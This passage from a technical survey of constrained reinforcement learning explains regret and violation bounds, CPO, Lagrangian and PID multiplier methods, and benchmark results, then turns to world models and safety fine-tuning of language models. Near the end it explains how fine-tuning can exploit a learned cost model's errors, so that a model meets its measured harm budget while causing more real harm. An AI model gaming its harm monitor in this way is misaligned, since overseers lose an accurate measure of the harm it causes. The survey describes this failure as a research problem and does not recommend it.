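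An agent that doesn't know $C$ can run several copies of this algorithm, each with a different guess for $C$: 2, 4, 8 and so on. A million episodes require 20 copies. In each episode, a master algorithm picks one copy to follow, based on how well the copies have done. Copies with high guesses exceed the budget more freely and may collect more reward, so the master subtracts a penalty for positive violation. Setting that penalty requires a positive Slater margin and a known lower bound on that margin.

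Corruption measures rare disturbances well but steady trends poorly. Suppose the cost of a hazard rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 trips. The change is slow and predictable, yet $C$ is about 250. A moving benchmark would only have to lower its shortcut rate from 1 to 0.5, so $M = 1$.

### Letting rewards change for free

The 2024 bound also becomes useless when an adversary chooses the rewards, even if the costs never change, because $C$ includes changes in rewards. Yet S-OPS achieves $\sqrt{K}$ regret in that case. Stradi and colleagues address this weakness in the 2026 bandit paper by counting only changes in the costs.

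If the learner sees every action's cost after each round, it achieves regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt{K} + C$ without knowing $C$. The difficulty is that the best strategy may look unsafe at first, because early costs were unusually high. The proof compares the learner with a moving mixture that gives the best strategy a weight of

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + 2C/k}$$

in round $k$ and puts the rest on a strategy that is always safe by $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $C = 10$, the weight is one half in round 200 and 99% in round 20,000. The mixture always looks safe enough to stay in the learner's set of options, and the safe strategy's total weight is only of order $C/\rho$, up to a logarithm.

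A learner that sees only the cost of its chosen action faces a harder problem. Its error for an action includes $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that action. This error can be large for the best actions, because changing rewards may have led the learner to try them rarely. The algorithm therefore starts by trying every action about $\sqrt{K}$ times. Violation remains of order $\sqrt{K} + C$, but regret rises to order $\sqrt{K} + C\sqrt{K}$. With a million rounds and $C = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 101,000, compared with 1,100 when the learner sees all costs. Once $C$ reaches $\sqrt{K}$, the regret bound is no better than the trivial limit of $K$. Stradi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some extra regret is unavoidable here.

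### From bandits to CMDPs

The impossibility result applies to CMDPs automatically, because a bandit is a CMDP with one state and one step. Positive results need a separate proof, and some of them do not have one yet:

| Benchmark | Regret | Violation | Proved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the best unconstrained reward | $\sqrt{K}$ | Net, $\sqrt{K}$ | CMDPs |
| Best policy that is safe in every episode | $\sqrt{K}$ | Positive, $\sqrt{K}$ | CMDPs, all costs visible afterwards |
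| Moving strategy that is safe in every round | $\min\{\sqrt{MK}, W^{1/3}K^{2/3}\}$ | Net, $\sqrt{K}$ | Bandits |
| Safe on average, $C$ counts rewards and costs | $\sqrt{K} + C$ | Positive, $\sqrt{K} + C$ | CMDPs |
| Safe on average, $C$ counts costs only | $\sqrt{K} + C$ | Positive, $\sqrt{K} + C$ | Bandits, all costs visible afterwards |
| Safe on average, $C$ counts costs only | $\sqrt{K} + C\sqrt{K}$ | Positive, $\sqrt{K} + C$ | Bandits |

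All the CMDP results in the table allow unknown but fixed dynamics. The 2026 paper remarks that bandits and CMDPs handle unknown constraints in essentially the same way, which suggests that its results could carry over. But the initial exploration phase is an obstacle, because a CMDP agent has to reach the right state before it can try an action there, whereas a bandit learner can try any action 1,000 times just by choosing it. If even the best policy reaches that state only once in 1,000 episodes, 1,000 tries take about a million episodes, which is the whole run when $\sqrt{K} = 1{,}000$.

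Changing dynamics can cause the same trouble as changing costs. If a hazard always costs 1, but its probability falls from 0.2 to either 0 or 0.1 halfway through, every number in the driver's table stays the same. Zhu and colleagues cite Ding and Lavaei (2022) and Wei and others (2023), who allow rewards, costs and dynamics all to change, within a limit on the total variation. Both papers bound only net violation. According to Stradi and colleagues (2024), the regret in both papers grows much faster with $K$ than $\sqrt{K}$ even when the total variation is a small constant.

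## What do deep reinforcement learning methods do in practice?

The tabular algorithms rely on visit counts, which are useless for a robot with dozens of sensors because it almost never sees exactly the same state twice. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tests safe methods on simulated robots, including a sphere that moves around a floor and observes 62 numbers at every step. Splitting each number into only ten levels would give $10^{62}$ states. Nearly all the counts would stay at zero, so the margins of error would never shrink, and no computer could store a linear program with a variable for every state and action.

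Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tables with neural networks. One network is the policy, which turns an observation into action probabilities. Other networks, called critics, predict the reward and the cost that follow a state. A network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, but its predictions usually lack a reliable margin of error. The agent therefore has no set of plausible dynamics to plan with, optimistically or pessimistically.

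The agent has to estimate even the current policy's cost, by running the policy and averaging the cost over episodes. Suppose the cost budget is 25, the agent runs 30 episodes between updates, and the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30. The average then has a standard error of about 5.5, more than a fifth of the budget.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

When an agent updates its policy, it has data only from the old one. The new policy may visit different states, and the agent can't predict which ones without knowing the dynamics. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) changes the policy in small steps and treats each new policy as if it visited the same states as the old one.

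Their method, CPO, uses the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the estimated cost of a new policy $\pi'$ is

$$V_c^{\pi} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. On the two roads this estimate is exact, because the driver's only decision is at the start, which every policy visits. In general it is wrong by an amount that depends on how much the policy has changed. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost exceeds the estimate by at most

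$$\frac{2\gamma\,\omega}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D(\pi',\pi),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities and $\omega$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state.

If the agent adds this error term to the estimate and keeps the sum within the budget, every new policy is safe. The guarantee requires exact expectations and a safe first policy, which corresponds to the baseline policy in the tabular methods. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the agent can hardly change its policy.

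CPO therefore drops the error term and only limits the size of each change. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, may be at most $\xi$. The new policy's cost can then exceed the budget by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\xi}\,\gamma\,\omega}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\xi = 0.01$, this bound is about $1{,}400\,\omega$. If each step costs at most 1, every policy's discounted cost is at most 100, so the bound is informative only when $\omega$ is below about 0.07.

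The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues run adds further approximations. In each round it goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy and use the data to estimate its cost and how reward and cost change with the network's parameters.
2. Treat reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic. Find the step that raises reward most while keeping the cost within the budget and the divergence below $\xi$.
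3. If no such step exists because the policy is too far over the budget, take a step that only lowers cost.
4. Shorten the step until the estimated cost and the divergence meet their limits.

Step 2 produces a Lagrange multiplier as a by-product. CPO recomputes it from scratch in every round, whereas a primal-dual method carries its multiplier over to the next round.

The proof does not cover the linear approximation or the sampling error. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

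"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit for most of training, while a primal-dual method with the same kind of policy update sometimes exceeded it. Fixed penalties did worse. When a four-legged robot was trained on the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

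### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a popular method for unconstrained problems. It limits policy changes more simply than CPO does. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one has left a narrow range, such as 0.7 to 1.3, PPO gives no further credit for moving it further in that direction. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with a Lagrange multiplier. The resulting loop is:

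1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and compute the average cost per episode.
2. Use that average to raise or lower the multiplier $\lambda$.
3. Update the critics, and use them to estimate how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average, for reward and for cost.
4. Apply PPO to the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage.

Lagrangian deep RL methods run the primal-dual loop with noisy estimates in place of known values. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that existing proofs show convergence to a policy within the budget under certain assumptions. Those proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. No result guarantees that the policies produced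 during training are safe.

### Controlling the multiplier

The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian depends on the running total of past excess. Engineers call such a rule integral control, and they usually combine it with two other terms. Stooke and colleagues do the same for the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k = \big[K_P\,(\hat V_k - \alpha) + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,[\hat V_k - \hat V_{k-1}]_+\big]_+, \qquad I_k = \big[I_{k-1} + \hat V_k - \alpha\big]_+ .$$

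Here $\hat V_k$ is the estimated cost in round $k$. The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, reacts to the current excess, and the derivative term, with gain $K_D$, reacts to a rise in cost even before the cost reaches the budget. Setting both gains to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost climbs from 25 to 45 and then falls to 15. With $K_I = 0.01$, $K_P = 0.02$ and $K_D = 0.01$, the multiplier moves as follows:

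| Cost | Integral term only | With proportional term | With all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the integral term alone, the multiplier is at its peak when the cost returns to the budget, so it keeps pushing the cost below the budget. Adding the proportional term makes the multiplier peak at the same time as the cost and drop quickly afterwards.

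On the two roads, the proportional term acts like friction. Suppose the driver changes the shortcut rate $x$ at a speed equal to the shortcut's value after the charge, $1 - 0.2\lambda$, and ignore the limits on $x$ and $\lambda$. In continuous time, the rate then follows

$$x'' + 0.04\,K_P\,x' + 0.04\,K_I\,(x - 0.5) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. If $K_P$ is zero, the rate swings around 0.5 forever. Any positive $K_P$ makes the swings die out.

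Stooke and colleagues derive the same damping effect for general smooth problems with exact gradients. They leave a rigorous analysis for future work, and their derivation does not cover noisy cost estimates. Their algorithm keeps separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier may change quickly. It also divides the combined gradient by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause a huge policy change.

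### The first standard benchmark

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provides common tasks for comparing such methods. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The robot is a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo", and the layout changes in every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1.

Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and trained each method with three random seeds. Training lasted 10 million steps for the point and the car and 100 million for Doggo. A run that used exactly its budget in every episode would include 250,000 unsafe steps for the point or the car and 2.5 million for Doggo.

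The table reports results for the trained policy and the training process separately. The final violation is how far the trained policy's average cost exceeds the budget, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. The results are averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that plain PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1. TRPO is the unconstrained method that CPO builds on.

| Method | Final reward | Final violation | Cost rate in training |
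|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO did much worse than the Lagrangian methods at meeting the budget, contrary to the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors, which matter more on harder tasks. They also left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues used. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget but gave up most of the reward. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian got almost no reward, although plain PPO learned to walk well.

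The cost rate measures harm directly because it counts every unsafe step, even those within the budget. But steady and fluctuating behaviour can produce the same cost rate, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge.

Stooke and colleagues summed the amount by which the constraint cost exceeded its limit over training. On four Safety Gym tasks, adding a proportional term to the multiplier update reduced this total for a wide range of integral gains. A very large integral gain also removed the swings in cost, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the final reward fell.

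*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, however, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a car task, training episodes had an average cost of 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with it and 64 without it. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining budget to the state, had an average cost of 0.2.

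### A larger test in 2026

The CRAX benchmark runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes much longer experiments practical. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps and ten seeds for each combination. The cost budget was again 25 per episode, and they call a result safe if the trained policy's average cost is below that.

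| Method | How it treats cost | Safe results out of 24 | Highest final cost | Best safe reward, times out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,245 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward with weight 1 | 12 | 418 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Ordinary multiplier | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID-controlled multiplier | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Makes the remaining budget part of the state | 6 | 481 | 1 |
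| P3O | Penalty that grows while cost is over budget | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limited policy changes with a cost bound | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |

PPOPID did better than its count of safe results suggests, since none of its five failures exceeded the budget by more than 6%. PPOCost's results show again that a fixed penalty weight is unreliable. At the easiest level, a weight of 1 led to a cost of 151 when the sphere had to push a block and a cost of 1 when a humanoid had to run below a speed limit.

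PPOSauté did far worse than the results in *Saute RL* suggest. Tomilin and colleagues found it more sensitive to its settings than the other methods they tested. It ignored the budget when one discount factor was 0.95. Raising that factor to 0.999 made it meet the budget, but it then earned almost no reward, or even negative reward, on two of three tasks.

An agent can also achieve a low final cost by doing very little. On the hardest version of one task, in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four feet off the ground, five methods met the budget but earned a reward of 0.1 or less. Plain PPO also stayed within the budget in three of the 24 cases, so a safe result in those cases is weak evidence that a method handles constraints well.

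The ranking by reward depends heavily on ordinary PPO settings. On the easiest block-pushing task, narrowing the permitted change in action probabilities from 30% to 10% raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, above FOCOPS at about 50, with almost no change in cost. This comparison used only three seeds. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval around a final score averaged about ±40% of the score, compared with ±22% for five. The Safety Gym results also used three seeds, so the same caution applies to them.

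CRAX measures violation during training as the average excess over the budget. It adds up only the cost above the budget, then divides by the length of training and by the budget. Tomilin and colleagues report this measure for four methods at the easiest level. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O had a final cost of 19.3, but its average excess during training was more than the entire budget. If its training episodes had the same costs as the measured ones, its total cost above the budget was over 6 million units in 500 million steps.

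PPOPID violated the budget less during training than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded it, which supports Stooke and colleagues. It is unclear how much these figures include the effects of exploration, because the paper describes its costs as averages over evaluation episodes in one place and as sums from training episodes in another.

Learning from camera images was even harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method Tomilin and colleagues tried, including plain PPO, learned a meaningful policy.

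Other papers set a stricter budget. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit at zero on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and trains for 20 million steps. It reports average costs over the last 50 training episodes, which leaves out most of the harm done while learning.

### Training inside a learned model

All the methods in CRAX are model-free, so they learn about dangers mainly by encountering them. Ray and colleagues had pointed out that a model-free method without stored experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Model-based methods learn a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next and often the reward and cost that will follow. The agent can then practise in episodes generated by the model, where its mistakes do no real harm.

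*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares agents on a driving task where grass is off limits. Agents that trained only inside a learned model had no unsafe steps during that training, while DRQV2, a model-free method that learned in the real environment, spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. But DRQV2 was only trying to maximise reward, and the count of zero leaves out the collection of data for the learned model, which can also involve unsafe steps.

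A learned model can also miss hazards. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot moves through a maze while a network learns which states are hazardous. After 30,000 steps of initial training, the network recognised 20–30% of them, and it took about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. An agent that relied on the early version would treat most hazards as safe and plan routes through them.

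Several papers report very low constraint costs for SafeDreamer, a method that trains a policy inside a world model. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which proposes a rival method, SafeDreamer had very few violations but earned much less reward. It failed to learn some legged-robot tasks on which model-free methods succeeded. In the same experiments, PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward and had more violations with a cost limit of 2 than with a limit of 25, which is a reason not to rely on a lower limit alone.

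World models require a lot of computation. *PIGDreamer* (2025) reports that 2 million training iterations took an average of about 28 hours for SafeDreamer and 34 hours for its own method. It also lists final costs between 3.1 and 12.4 for a comparison method labelled "Distill" on five Safety Gymnasium tasks. Those costs are well below the usual budget of 25, but they describe the trained policy and don't include costs incurred during training.

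Another approach checks each action before the agent takes it. *RECREG* (2026) compares several methods built on DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model algorithm, in Safety Gym. The unconstrained version earned the most reward and hardly reduced its violations. Two methods that override dangerous actions had low violation rates but less reward, and an augmented Lagrangian method fell in between. The violation rates were measured throughout training, with five seeds, so they include mistakes made while learning.

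*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, in the long run, training with a suitable filter on actions loses no reward compared with training directly under the same hard constraints. In its experiments, approximate filters sharply reduced or eliminated violations during training. But the filter has to recognise unsafe actions from the start, so its designer must already know enough about the dynamics to identify them.

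### Language models

Developers can also use constraints when they fine-tune a language model. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues use human judgements to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a separate cost model that scores harm. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two scores during fine-tuning. Ray and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that techniques for learning rewards from human data could also work for costs.

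When a language model generates plain text, the dynamics are known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The main uncertainty is in the cost model, which only approximates human judgement. Fine-tuning can make the error worse, because it favours helpful answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. The language model can then stay within the budget as measured by the cost model while causing more harm than the budget was meant to allow.

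The dynamics are unknown again once the model acts through tools. If it runs a program or sends an e-mail, the text it sees next depends on a computer or person whose response it can't fully predict, and an action that looks harmless may cause harm several steps later.

*SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model practises inside a network that predicts video of what each movement would lead to. It is trained with a Lagrangian version of GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, using separate estimates of task success and safety cost. The video network learns from clean recordings but makes long predictions from its own imperfect frames, so errors can accumulate. *SafeDojo* sometimes freezes the input frames during the video network's training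 to make it more robust. A policy that stays within the cost limit in predicted video may still exceed it on a real robot if the prediction leaves out a collision.
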